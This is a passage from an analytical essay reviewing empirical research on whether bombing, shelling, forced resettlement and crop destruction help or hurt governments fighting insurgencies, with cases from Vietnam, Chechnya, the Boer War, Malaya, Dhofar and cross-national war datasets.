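Kocher and colleagues had already found that bombing helped the Viet Cong, though their method was weaker. They studied more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969, using American ratings of who controlled each one and a count of the air strikes within two kilometres in September. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, half of those not bombed in September had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39% of those bombed. Among hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of those bombed remained so in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed.

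But planners may have bombed places where the insurgents were about to gain anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to remove this problem by using the July and August ratings to predict bombing in September, then testing whether the predicted bombing led to insurgent gains by December, with the September rating held constant. This works only if those earlier ratings are related to control in December solely through the bombing and the September rating.

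Dell and Querubin think that condition is unlikely to hold, and the size of the estimates suggests they are right. In one version, bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 points towards the insurgents, but the scale only runs from 1 to 5. A likely reason is that each month's rating was a rough guess. If so, the July and August ratings contain information about insurgent strength that is not in the September rating, and the method wrongly attributes the effect of that strength to the bombs.

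Kocher and colleagues also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, which gave more believable estimates. A hamlet fully under insurgent control was about 13 percentage points more likely to remain so if it was bombed. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, so this is supporting evidence at best. The government was gaining ground in South Vietnam as a whole in late 1969, the period they studied, so bombing could lose hamlets for a side that was otherwise doing well.

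### Marines and soldiers on either side of a boundary

The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the US Army the region next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages to work with local security forces, avoided heavy weapons there, built schools, and provided medical care. The Army preferred large search-and-destroy operations with heavy firepower. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the regions, where the terrain and earlier attacks were similar.

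On the Marine side of the boundary, the Viet Cong were less likely to have an armed presence and attacked hamlets less often. But their political branch was about equally active on both sides, and the difference in the overall measure of security was too small to distinguish from zero. In opinion surveys, people in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The survey comparison is cruder, because only 13 surveyed hamlets lay within 25 kilometres of the boundary and Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometres away.

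The boundary comparison can't isolate the effect of using less firepower, because the Marines also provided more services and their officers could spend a whole one-year tour in combat, whereas Army officers usually spent six months. The Viet Cong also attacked troops less often on the Marine side, but the Army deliberately sent soldiers out to draw attacks, so some of that gap may reflect tactics rather than insurgent strength. The results still suggest that an army could use less firepower near villages without losing ground to insurgents, at least if it replaced the firepower with something else.

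### Harassing fire in Chechnya

Russian troops returned to Chechnya in October 1999, and by the spring of 2000 the rebels had switched from open battle to ambushes and mines. Lyall studied 159 artillery strikes that landed in or near populated places between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

About 71% of the shelling came from a base at Shali, which used harassing fire. Gunners fire at irregular intervals, on random days and for varying lengths of time, without any sign that the enemy is there, to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. The US Army used the same method in Vietnam, where it accounted for 88% of the Army's artillery rounds in districts that the historian Austin Long examined. The rest of the shelling in Chechnya came from Khankala, the main Russian base, and Lyall attributes most of it to drunkenness and accidents. He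 cites prosecutions of drunk soldiers, complaints from villagers, and a Russian commander who said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells" and claim combat pay.

If the gunners paid no attention to which villages were helping the rebels, differences between shelled and unshelled villages should show what the shelling did. As a further precaution, Lyall also paired each shelled village with an unshelled one of similar size, poverty and altitude, among other traits. Both villages had similar numbers of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps (house-to-house searches for rebels) in the ninety days before the shelling. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people that the Russians shelled on 5 June 2005, with Guni, a village of 710. There had been no rebel attacks or sweeps in either village during those ninety days. He then counted rebel attacks in both villages over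 the next ninety days.

| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Paired villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell slightly in the paired villages too, so Lyall subtracts that decline from the decline in the shelled villages:

(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.61 + 0.10 = −0.51.

A fall of 0.51 from a starting level of 2.11 is about 24%. Over the 159 strikes, it comes to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 136, so the true reduction could be from about 8% to 40%. Strikes that killed or wounded people were followed by no more attacks than harmless ones, and possibly fewer.

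Lyall estimates that the attacks the shelling prevented would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people. Even if the estimate is right, that is more than three civilians killed for every death prevented on the Russian side within ninety days.

The result fits deterrence less well than it first appears. Lyall's comparison is convincing to the extent that the shelling was unrelated to what villagers did, but in that case villagers could not make themselves safer by expelling the rebels. Some apparently understood this. One village leader told the human-rights group Memorial that the soldiers fired whenever they got drunk. Villagers may still have blamed the rebels for bringing the war to them, as Lyall suggests, but he has no data on villagers confronting the rebels. The shelling may also have limited the rebels' ability to attack,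 both by restricting their movements, which was the purpose of harassing fire, and by leaving unexploded ordnance in the forests.

### Objections to the Chechen result

Some critics doubt that the fire was random. In Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), the data scientist Drew Conway wrote that he found it hard to accept harassing fire as truly random, given what he knew of US Army practice. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, argue that governments are more likely to use indiscriminate violence in forested and ethnically uniform areas, because information is harder to gather there. If they are right, gunners may have favoured some places even when they had no particular target.

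Lyall's checks partly address this objection. The strikes were spread evenly over the week, with 19 to 24 on each day. Altitude was the best single predictor of whether the Russians shelled a village, and it was only slightly better than a coin toss. But Lyall did not compare the villages' forest cover, and he concedes that the Russians may have had private information about particular villages. For that reason he matched villages on recent attacks and sweeps, which he notes takes the study outside the strict framework of a natural experiment. The Vietnamese comparison is stronger here because Dell and Querubin know the rule that put hamlets on one side of a cut-off or the other.

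Rebels may also have moved their attacks elsewhere. Lyall tested this by looking at villages within five kilometres. Average attacks fell by similar amounts in the neighbours of shelled villages (from 1.55 to 1.43) and of the paired villages (from 1.72 to 1.62), so there is no sign that violence moved nearby. He also points out that most Chechen rebels were organised by village and rarely raided across district lines. The test would still miss attacks that took place further away or more than ninety days later.

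The ninety-day window is the study's most serious weakness. Lyall defends it by measuring the time between a strike and a village's next attack. That attack was most likely to come within two weeks, and almost none came after the seventy-fifth day. But in a village that had averaged two attacks every three months, the next attack may have had nothing to do with revenge. Its timing also doesn't show whether the shelling led to additional attacks a year later.

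Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, found such delayed attacks in ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005. They separate random violence from retributive violence, which soldiers use to punish a village. After random violence, attacks came in the same area, but not for at least six months. After retributive violence, attacks took at least nine months and came in other areas, because the men seeking revenge did not want their own villages punished again. Lyall's window would have missed both reactions, and his test of neighbouring villages used the same window.

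Souleimanov and Siroky accept that both kinds of violence reduced attacks in the short term and in the places the soldiers targeted, but they dispute that this made the violence effective. Their evidence can show that avengers waited and travelled, but it doesn't include a count of later attacks to compare with Lyall's 81 missing ones. So nobody knows whether the shelling reduced the total number of attacks or only postponed them. The retributive cases also contain some evidence for deterrence, because fear of further punishment stopped men from fighting near home, though they still fought elsewhere.

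### Why the two wars might differ

The difference in how long the studies observed their subjects probably does not explain their different results. Dell and Querubin followed hamlets until the Americans withdrew in 1973, while Lyall followed villages for three months, but the harm in Vietnam appeared quickly. In the same quarter as the strikes, average bombing lowered the chance that a hamlet belonged to the more secure group by 19 percentage points, compared with an average of 65%. Kocher and colleagues also found insurgent gains within three months. If shelling in Chechnya had worked the same way, Lyall should have seen at least some of the damage.

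Kocher and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure matters. They measured control, while Lyall counted attacks, which can also fall when rebels hold a village firmly. This is a good reason to be careful with the Chechen result, but it does not explain the contradiction, because Dell and Querubin also measured attacks and found that they rose. However, Dell and Querubin's short-run estimates for single outcomes are noisier than their long-run ones, so a combination of the two explanations remains possible, in which attacks in Vietnam rose mainly after the first three months.

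In 2000 the Chechen rebels had some seventy or eighty bands of ten to twenty-five fighters each, and their leaders were bitterly divided. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy, full-time units that could move between districts, and direct support from North Vietnam. Kocher and colleagues think that villagers could put pressure on a small local band more easily than on an organisation like the Viet Cong. Lyall's own theory also predicts that weak rebels without outside support will give in to villagers most readily.

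This is the most plausible explanation, but the data can't test it well. Strength, organisation and outside supply all differed between the two wars, so comparing them cannot show which of these mattered, if any did. One of Dell and Querubin's results also fits the explanation poorly. The village guerrilla squads that grew after bombing were made up of part-time local fighters, who depended on their neighbours much as the Chechens did. Perhaps the larger organisation behind them protected them from local pressure, but neither study measured that.

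The amount of violence may matter too. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues from data on Chechnya and 71 countries that repression increases opposition at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme levels, where rebels can no longer replace their losses. Vietnam is hard to place below such a threshold. One careful estimate puts civilian deaths from military operations in South Vietnam at 300,000, nearly 2% of roughly 17 million people. Lyall's range for civilian deaths in Chechnya is 15,000 to 25,000, also around 2% of a population of roughly a million. Zhukov finds that the threshold varies from place to place, so it could have been higher in Vietnam. But unless someone can estimate the threshold in advance, it can be used to explain almost any result after the fact.

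All these comparisons of bombed and unbombed villages could miss deterrence if fear of bombardment restrained every village in the country, including those that were never hit. Dell and Querubin found no sign that seeing a neighbour bombed made people support the Viet Cong less, which counts against such an effect in Vietnam. Lyall ran a similar check in Chechnya and also found no sign of deterrence, but he looked only at attacks from neighbouring villages over ninety days.

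A rule against planned strikes near inhabited hamlets when intelligence was weak would probably have helped the United States. It could still have allowed aircraft to support troops in battle, which accounted for only about a tenth of sorties. The subset argument's assumption of correct judgement failed here, because American planners were free to bomb and misjudged what bombing would do.

A rule against harassing fire would have exposed Russia to about half an additional rebel attack over three months for each strike avoided. Whether Russia would still have been worse off after a year depends on how many of the delayed attacks that Souleimanov and Siroky describe would have been prevented by the rule. Lyall also notes that the Russian army never tried to win over the population, so he compares shelled villages with villages that it treated harshly in other ways. His comparison cannot show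 how shelling would have compared with a campaign like the Marines'.

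## Removing the population and food that rebels depend on

Harassing fire may have reduced attacks in Chechnya by making it dangerous for rebels to move, whatever the villagers thought of it. Armies have applied a similar principle in whole campaigns, burning crops, killing livestock and moving people into guarded settlements so that civilians can't feed or hide rebels even if they want to. These campaigns are the best evidence that brutality can work.

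### Deprivation and punishment

An army that punishes civilians is trying to deter them from helping rebels, and it fails if the punishment makes them more angry than afraid. Moving civilians away or taking their food removes their means of helping, so it can work even on people who hate the army.

Suppose a thousand farms can each spare ten sacks of grain a year, and 40% of the farmers give theirs to the rebels, who get 4,000 sacks. If the army burns a few farms as a warning, and this angers enough neighbours that 50% of farmers now give, the rebels get about 5,000. If the army instead destroys so much of the harvest that each farm can spare only one sack, the rebels get at most 1,000, even if every farmer supports them.

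Anger still matters if the rebels have another source of food. Suppose a friendly state sends them 5,000 sacks a year. Destroying the harvest then cuts their supply from 9,000 sacks to 6,000 at most, and ruined farmers may volunteer to fight for the rebels.

Real campaigns usually mix the two methods. Burning a farm removes food, but it also punishes the farmer and warns the neighbours.

### Farms, camps and wire in the Boer War

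In October 1899 Britain went to war with the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two republics in southern Africa governed by Boers, the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. The British had taken both capitals by June 1900, but the Boers fought on as guerrillas for two more years. They had about 60,000 men available to fight, according to Real Time History's *The 2nd Boer War*, and every fighter was a mounted rifleman. Their units, called commandos, relied on farms for food, shelter and information.

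The British attacked this support in three ways. They burned about 30,000 farms, according to *The South African War as humanitarian crisis* (2016). They moved the rural population into camps, which by 1902 held 117,000 Boers and 119,000 Black Africans, according to the World History Encyclopedia. And they built lines of blockhouses (small forts) joined by barbed wire, which divided the country into sections that mounted columns could sweep one at a time.

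Historians usually estimate that about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died of hunger and disease in the camps, though the records for Black Africans are much poorer. By December 1901, the camps had not ended the war, and people in them were still dying. Sir Alfred Milner, the British high commissioner, had supported interning civilians in 1900, but that month he wrote to London about the camps, "The whole thing, I think now, has been a mistake" (quoted in Kreienbaum, *A Sad Fiasco*).

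The Boers surrendered less than six months later, on 31 May 1902. Their delegates passed a resolution that listed first the devastation of the country, which had destroyed their means of subsistence, and then the suffering and deaths in the camps. The first reason is deprivation, while the second is closer to coercion, since fighters gave up partly because they feared what would happen to their families. André Wessels also writes in *The Anglo-Boer War (1899-1902) and its consequences* that news and rumours from the camps made men on commando think seriously about whether to continue.

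The Boer War is good evidence that the British campaign as a whole worked, but weaker evidence that each part of it did. Britain sent more than 400,000 troops and might have won without the camps. The camps may even have helped the commandos by freeing them from looking after their families. In December 1901 the British commander, Lord Kitchener, told his columns to stop bringing families in, which left the commandos to care for them.

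### Downes's four conditions

In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), the political scientist Alexander Downes used the Boer War to work out when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. Plakoudas (2015), in *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency*, lists four conditions from Downes's work that must all be met: a small population, a small territory, no outside help for the rebels, and local people who are firmly committed to the rebel cause.

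The grain example suggests a reason for the last condition. If only 40% of farmers help the rebels, an army that ruins everyone can drive the other 60% to the rebels' side. The army has few neutral people left to alienate if nearly all the farmers already help the rebels.

The Boer republics fit most of this list. They had few people, no coast, and no foreign army coming to help them, but they covered about 400,000 square kilometres, more than modern Germany. Britain had to divide the territory into small areas with wire and blockhouses, which took far more money and soldiers than most governments can spare. "Small" therefore has to mean small relative to the army's resources, which makes the condition harder to check before a war is over.

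Plakoudas writes that between 1928 and 1932 Italy deported more than half of the nomadic Arab population of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, to concentration camps. Within three years 40% of the internees had died of disease and starvation, and the rebels had lost the support they needed to go on fighting.

Spain tried the same method in Cuba and lost. From February 1896 General Valeriano Weyler drove nearly the whole rural population into guarded towns and villages, where so many people died that the foreign press called him a butcher. The United States went to war with Spain in 1898, and Spain lost the island. American leaders had several motives, but the Cubans' suffering had become a powerful argument for intervention. Downes's condition about outside help may therefore depend partly on the method itself, because a government that starves civilians can prompt another country to side with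 rebels who had no ally before.

### Who controls the village

Kalyvas's theory of territorial control helps explain where armies use this kind of violence. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, he distinguishes areas the government controls, areas the insurgents control, and contested areas between them. Insurgents control an area when they can keep government forces out day and night, so the government cannot collect taxes or draft young men there.

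Selective violence depends on informers, who need protection. A villager in an area firmly held by rebels risks his life by talking to the government. He is not much safer in an evenly contested area, where the rebels may come back at night. He is most useful to the government where it has the upper hand but some rebels remain. The government has few informers in areas it cannot enter, so its violence there is likely to be indiscriminate.

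Data on South Vietnamese hamlets fit this pattern. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* that American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the rebels dominated most. The rebels used selective violence mainly where they had predominant but incomplete control. Violence was less common in the most contested areas.

In his dissertation *Breaking Insurgent Economies* (George Washington University, December 2025), Stephen Rangazas concludes that indiscriminate violence used as punishment, which he calls "punitive violence", is counterproductive, particularly in contested areas. He also concludes that indiscriminate violence used for deprivation, which he calls "economic violence", weakens insurgents in areas they control.

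A plausible explanation is that people in contested areas can still shift their support to either side, so the government has more to lose by hurting them. Rebels tax the harvest and recruit the young men in areas they hold, and the government gets nothing from those areas, so ruining the economy there mostly hurts the rebels and the civilians.

Three chapters of the dissertation use statistics and archival records from Vietnam to study forced resettlement, chemical crop destruction, bombing and collective punishment. Some of their evidence comes from insurgent-held parts of the Mekong Delta between 1964 and 1970, where the violence exhausted people rather than mobilising them, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Rangazas.

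This is compatible with Dell and Querubin's results, because most of the hamlets they studied were still partly under government control. It is harder to reconcile with Kocher and colleagues, who found that bombing helped the Viet Cong even in hamlets the Viet Cong fully controlled. Perhaps bombs did less economic damage than herbicide and resettlement. Selection effects could also have distorted either result. The Viet Cong suffered heavy losses in their 1968 Tet Offensive, and any study that runs to 1970 has to separate those losses from the effects of ruined harvests.

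An article on HistoryNet is more critical of crop destruction in Vietnam. It argues that American officials had limited evidence that spraying crops worked and ignored much better evidence of the political harm it did. They tried to spray only the insurgents' crops, but could not reliably tell them from civilians' crops.

To test his argument outside Vietnam, Rangazas also examined all major insurgencies in Southeast Asia from 1825 to 2025, and three foreign interventions, by Japan in China, France in Indochina and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Including every major insurgency in the region helps guard against relying on a few famous victories. But none of the three intervening powers won, and neither did the United States in Vietnam, so an army can weaken an insurgency for years by wrecking the economy around it and still lose the war.

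Nationalist rebels in western Ukraine fought on after the Red Army drove out the Germans in 1944, and the Soviet authorities deported around 200,000 people, many of them relatives of rebels. Yuri Zhukov studied the secret-police records and concluded that resettlement helped suppress rebel violence. Deporting fighters' families took away a source of food and shelter, but the threat of deportation also gave fighters a reason to surrender, and Soviet forces were killing and capturing rebels in the same districts. The case therefore does not show how much of the decline in violence came from deprivation.

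### Malaya and Dhofar

Britain's victory over communist insurgents in Malaya is the standard example of winning "hearts and minds", the idea that a government beats rebels by reforming itself and treating civilians well. Jacqueline Hazelton, then at the US Naval War College, rejects this account in *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy* (2017). She argues that governments win by winning over rival elites with small concessions, controlling civilians by force to cut off the rebels' supplies, and attacking the rebels directly. These elites include warlords, traditional rulers and business leaders, who can provide fighters and information.

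The Malayan insurgents had between 5,000 and 10,000 fighters at their peak and drew most of their support from poor ethnic Chinese workers living at the edge of the jungle. Between 1950 and 1960 the British forced more than 500,000 people into guarded "New Villages". Soldiers surrounded a settlement at dawn, rounded up the inhabitants, burned the houses, and slaughtered the animals or drove them off. Guards in the new settlements searched people twice a day. In some areas shops had to sell rice cooked, so that it would spoil in the heat before anyone could smuggle it to fighters in the jungle. The director of operations wrote in 1956 that the army was making progress by "screwing down the people in the strongest and sternest manner".

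Insurgents who surrendered in 1954 cited food shortages, along with military pressure and loss of faith in victory. This is unusually direct evidence that depriving insurgents of food had an effect. Hazelton also finds little sign that the government had won people over. British officials still reported considerable discontent in the New Villages in 1957.

In Dhofar, the southern region of Oman, British officers led the sultan's forces against a rebellion from 1965 to 1975. They surrounded the regional capital with barbed wire and searched everyone who passed through. They banned the movement of food on the coastal plain, burned crops, and put so much chlorine in some wells that the water was undrinkable. They also built the Hornbeam Line, a mined barrier stretching 35 miles inland from the coast. By the end of the war, walls and clearing operations had cut the rebels in the west off from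 85–90% of civilians and their resources. The main deal in this war was the sultan's amnesty. Rebels who accepted it formed militias, whose family connections and knowledge of the mountains helped the army find those still fighting.

Hazelton uses El Salvador as a contrast. Its army bombed villages, tortured people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes, but it never cut the links between civilians and rebels, and she found no deals with rival elites. The war ended in a negotiated peace in 1992. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), which adds Greece and the Philippines, she argues that deals and violence are both necessary but neither is sufficient, so her theory does not imply that more violence is always better. She writes that she does not advocate applying her findings.

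Hazelton studied only successful campaigns, which is the main weakness in her evidence. One victory without reform refutes the claim that governments must reform to win, but victories alone can't show that forcing people into camps raises the chance of winning, because losing governments did it too. France moved about two million Algerians and lost Algeria. South Vietnam moved villagers partly to deny the insurgents tax revenue, according to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, and it also lost. Hazelton concedes that Britain was likely to win in Malaya anyway, because the insurgents were few and unpopular and had no foreign support.

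Her dates are also open to dispute. She argues that force had removed the insurgent threat by 1949, before the government began giving villagers benefits systematically in 1952. But by her own figures, insurgent incidents fell from 507 a month in 1951 to 89 a month in 1954. Most of that fall came while the food controls and the benefits were both in place, so the benefits may have contributed to it. The British had also reviewed their methods in 1950 and begun using force more discriminately.

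In a RAND paper, *Government Responses to Armed Insurgency in Southeast Asia* (1985), Guy Pauker reached the more mixed conclusion that the region's new governments found democracy only a partial answer to insurgency, and needed military operations together with social and economic incentives. An essay published by E-International Relations criticizes Hazelton more directly, for reproducing justifications of brute force. It is not a strong reply, because it disputes that force alone can end an insurgency, which she doesn't claim, and presents a sentence describing the view she rejects as though it were her own opinion.

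### What the victors paid

Britain gained less from defeating the Boers than it seemed to in 1902. The peace terms committed Britain to pay £3 million for reconstruction and promised the Boers eventual self-government. By 1910 Louis Botha, one of the generals who had fought the British, was prime minister of a united South Africa. The camps damaged Britain's reputation abroad, split opinion at home, and became a central grievance of Afrikaner nationalism. Britain did keep South Africa in the empire, and Botha's government fought on its side in the First World War. Black South Africans bore much of the burden of reconciliation, because the peace terms postponed any decision on their voting rights until the Boers governed themselves.

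The political damage can be much greater when another power is looking for a reason to intervene. Plakoudas describes how the Ottoman Empire crushed a Bulgarian uprising within two months in 1876. Its troops massacred civilians, Russia went to war in response, and the defeated Ottomans had to accept a self-governing Bulgaria. The Ottomans used massacre rather than deprivation, but Spain's defeat in Cuba followed a similar course.

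In Vietnam, the United States sprayed about 21 million gallons of herbicide over roughly a third of the south's forests, according to *Environmental Legacies of the Vietnam War*. Reports in 1969 and 1970 that a contaminant caused birth defects united environmental and antiwar activists against the programme.

The victors in Malaya and Dhofar suffered much less. Britain had planned for Malayan independence since 1942 and in 1957 handed power to a friendly government. The communists took up arms again in 1968 but never came close to winning. Oman's sultan ruled for 45 years after the Dhofar war. Both cases are strong evidence against the claim that harsh methods always eventually harm the governments that use them.

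### Cutting off supplies with less harm

Much of the harm in these campaigns did nothing to reduce the rebels' supplies. The yearly death rate in the camps for white inmates peaked at about 34% in October 1901. It fell to about 7% by February 1902, after the government sent a commission to inspect the camps and improved conditions. The drop in deaths, including children's deaths from measles, gave the commandos no extra food. The deaths did put pressure on Boer fighters, some of whom might have fought longer if the internees had been kept healthy from the start. But the Boers surrendered after the death rate had fallen.

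Malaya is better evidence that an army can control food without causing mass death. Cooking the rice made it useless to guerrillas, but villagers could still eat it. The British could have provided clean water, decent housing and compensation for lost animals without letting any more food reach the guerrillas. In Dhofar, the barriers stopped supplies on their way to the rebels and did far less harm than poisoning wells.

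Additional Protocol II of 1977, which covers civil wars, bans starving civilians as a method of combat. It also forbids displacing them by force unless their own security or imperative military reasons demand it. A government that does move them must take all possible measures to provide shelter, hygiene, safety and food. That means paying for guards, doctors and supplies, which poor governments may not be able to afford.

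The rules hinder an army most where rebels and civilians eat from the same fields and the army cannot control the roads between them. Rationing doesn't work in a district that the army can't enter, but aircraft can still destroy the crops. Rangazas finds economic violence effective under these conditions, and this is also where a ban on it is most likely to deprive the army of a real military advantage.

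## Which side wins across many wars

Studies of villages can show whether shelling led to more attacks or fewer, but an army can pacify villages and still lose the war. To study final outcomes, political scientists compare many wars, sometimes across two centuries, recording how each side treated civilians and who won. They disagree about whether brutality helps a side win, partly because they count different wars and partly because governments don't choose brutality at random.

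### Hard wars and easy wars

In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, 40 are hard for any government because the rebels are strong, and the other 60 are easy. Governments fight brutally in 30 of the hard wars but in only 10 of the easy ones.

| | Brutal governments | Restrained governments |
|---|---|---|
| Hard wars | won 9 of 30 (30%) | won 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Easy wars | won 9 of 10 (90%) | won 40 of 50 (80%) |
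| All wars | won 18 of 40 (45%) | won 42 of 60 (70%) |

Brutality raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points in both kinds of war. But brutal governments win only 45% of their wars overall, against 70% for restrained ones, because three-quarters of their wars are hard. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that brutality loses wars. A fair comparison gives both kinds of government the same mix. If every government were brutal, they would win

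0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 90% = 66%

of the 100 wars, and if every government were restrained they would win

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 56%.

The error can also run the other way, making brutality look effective when it lowers the chance of winning. Suppose restrained governments win 80% of easy wars and 20% of hard ones, and brutality lowers each rate by ten points. If governments use brutality in 50 of 60 easy wars and 10 of 40 hard ones, brutal governments win 36 of their 60 wars (60%), while restrained ones win 14 of their 40 (35%).

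Real governments seem closer to the first example. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 non-combatants within five years. Mass killing was much more common in guerrilla wars than in others, and most likely where the guerrillas had strong civilian support or seriously threatened the regime. The paper examines when governments choose mass killing, not whether it works, but its results suggest that a simple count of victories will make mass killing look less effective than it is.

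Paul MacDonald points out in *Civilized Barbarism* (2023) that most studies of wartime harm to civilians cover wars between states or civil wars, even though colonial wars were very bloody. Including colonial wars would probably make brutality look more successful, but it wouldn't show that empires needed brutality to win, because they often fought peoples who had far fewer modern weapons.

Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that irregular civil wars, in which rebels avoid open battle, involve more violence against civilians than other civil wars and tend to end in government victory. Rebels win more often in conventional civil wars. A study that pooled all civil wars could therefore find a correlation between violence against civilians and government victory even if neither caused the other.

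Researchers usually respond by matching similar wars or controlling for differences statistically, but a war's difficulty is hard to record before anyone knows how it ended. Patrick Johnston used a better method to study the killing or capture of insurgent leaders. He compared successful attempts with failed ones, as START's *State use of legitimate and limited force* (2012) describes. Whether a missile hits the right car is partly luck, so the two sets of campaigns should otherwise be fairly alike. Insurgencies became less intense after the successful attempts, and governments that removed leaders were more likely to win. Jenna Jordan reached the opposite conclusion from 298 cases, finding that groups that had lost a leader declined less often, and that old and large groups were the hardest to break this way. Killing a commander is selective and can be lawful, so neither result is about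 brutality. Johnston's method comes close to a natural experiment at the level of whole campaigns, but nobody has found an equivalent for massacres.

### Strong states against weak opponents

The best-known study of asymmetric conflicts, Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), found that the stronger side won 88% of those that began between 1800 and 1849 but only 49% of those that began between 1950 and 1999. He attributes this change to how the two sides' strategies interact. Direct strategies (conventional attack and defence) aim at the enemy's armed forces. Indirect strategies aim at the enemy's will to fight, and include guerrilla warfare and what he calls barbarism, the deliberate and systematic targeting of non-combatants.

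He argues that the stronger side usually wins if both sides use the same kind of strategy, because it can use its strength quickly. If the two sides use different kinds, the war drags on, and the stronger side, which has less at stake, tends to give up first. Across 173 wars, the stronger side won 77% of those in which both sides used the same kind of strategy and 36% of the others. Barbarism and guerrilla warfare are both indirect strategies, so the theory predicts that barbarism will tend to beat guerrillas but will fail against an enemy that defends itself conventionally.

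The 77% also covers conventional armies that beat other conventional armies, so it is not the success rate of barbarism. The estimate for opposite approaches rests on just 22 wars. Adrien Schu's review for the French Ministry of Defence (2013) shows that some of the coding is also questionable. Arreguín-Toft classes the heavy American bombardment in South Vietnam as a conventional attack, even though it killed many civilians, and he judges that it failed. He counts the Phoenix programme, which hunted and assassinated Viet Cong leaders, as barbarism and as a success. In Kalyvas's terms, much of the bombardment was indiscriminate, while Phoenix was at least meant to be selective. Arreguín-Toft's coding therefore includes Phoenix among barbarism's successes but leaves the bombardment out of its failures.

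Schu has two further objections. The first is that in Vietnam and Afghanistan, the willingness to keep fighting seems to have mattered more than how the two sides' strategies matched up. Arreguín-Toft concedes that the Vietnamese communists were losing the military contest by 1969, yet the United States still lost the war, and Soviet barbarism in Afghanistan badly hurt many insurgent groups without producing a victory. The second is that even when both sides used the same approach, the share of wars won by weak actors rose from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something else must have changed. Lyall and Isaiah Wilson suggest it was mechanisation, because soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles learn less from the people around them.

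*Killing Civilians in Civil War* (Brandsch, 2020) cites Arreguín-Toft on both sides of the argument, listing his 2005 book among studies that found benefits from indiscriminate violence and an earlier paper among those that found harm. That paper, *The [F]utility of Barbarism* (2003), analysed interstate and colonial wars and concluded that barbarism generally raises the costs and risks of military operations and damages the peace that follows. According to an abstract the Belfer Center published for a later talk, barbarism was often effective before the First World War and has been counterproductive since the Second. These positions are compatible if barbarism can still beat guerrillas in the field but now does a government more harm elsewhere.

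### Insurgencies since 1944

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) covers all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Christopher Paul and three colleagues wrote a history of each war and coded it on nearly 300 factors. They set aside 12 wars in which they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome, whatever the government's soldiers did. According to Paul's summary article, they used the remaining 59 to test 24 ideas about how to fight insurgents. They found strong support for 17 and strong evidence against only one, "crush them", which meant escalating repression and collective punishment.

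They also sorted governments by strategy. Those that concentrated on eliminating the insurgents won 32% of the time, while those that tried to reduce people's reasons for rebelling, or did both, won 73%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of killing civilians, because a government can concentrate on fighting insurgents and still spare civilians. It may also concentrate on fighting because the insurgents are too strong for anything else, as in the hard wars in the table.

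An earlier version of the study covered 30 insurgencies and divided each war into phases. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) concluded that "repression wins phases, but usually not cases". This may be the most useful RAND result for judging studies such as Lyall's in Chechnya, because it suggests that a real short-term gain from repression often doesn't last. In *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, Paul and Clarke report that the best single predictor of government success in the same 30 wars was the ability to stop insurgents getting recruits, equipment and money.

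RAND also reports that the balance of good and bad practices perfectly predicted who won, a suspiciously strong result. START warns that some of RAND's variables may be tautological. The good practices include competent government and the bad ones include failure to adapt, and a historian who knows that a government lost will more readily judge it incompetent. Repression is easier to code independently of the outcome than competence is. But RAND compared winners with losers without anything comparable to the failed attempts in Johnston's study, so its evidence against repression is suggestive at most.

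### Wars between states

In a chapter of *Rethinking Violence* (2010), Alexander Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran found that states which victimised civilians in interstate wars were more likely to win, according to Air University Press's review of the book. Nearly all those victories came before about 1930. The exception was Israel's siege of Beirut in 1982.

The chapter allows for the fact that states don't choose victimisation at random, and it separates two forms. Coercive victimisation, such as bombing or blockading cities, tries to make the enemy give in. Eliminationist victimisation removes people from land that the attacker wants to keep. Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) attributes attacks on civilians to two motives: desperation to win and save soldiers' lives in long wars of attrition, and the intention to annex territory. Selection effects probably bias the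 results for the two forms in opposite directions. A state that starves enemy cities out of desperation was already in trouble, which makes coercion look useless. A state usually has to capture land before it can drive out the inhabitants, so expulsion will often go with victory even if it contributed nothing.

The change over time could mean that brutality stopped working, but it could equally reflect a decline in wars of conquest, in which states often expelled people and often won.

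### Democracies and small wars

Many writers believe that democracies lose to insurgents because their voters won't accept the brutality needed to win. Gil Merom makes a version of this argument in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), and the French defeat in Algeria and the American defeat in Vietnam seem to fit it.

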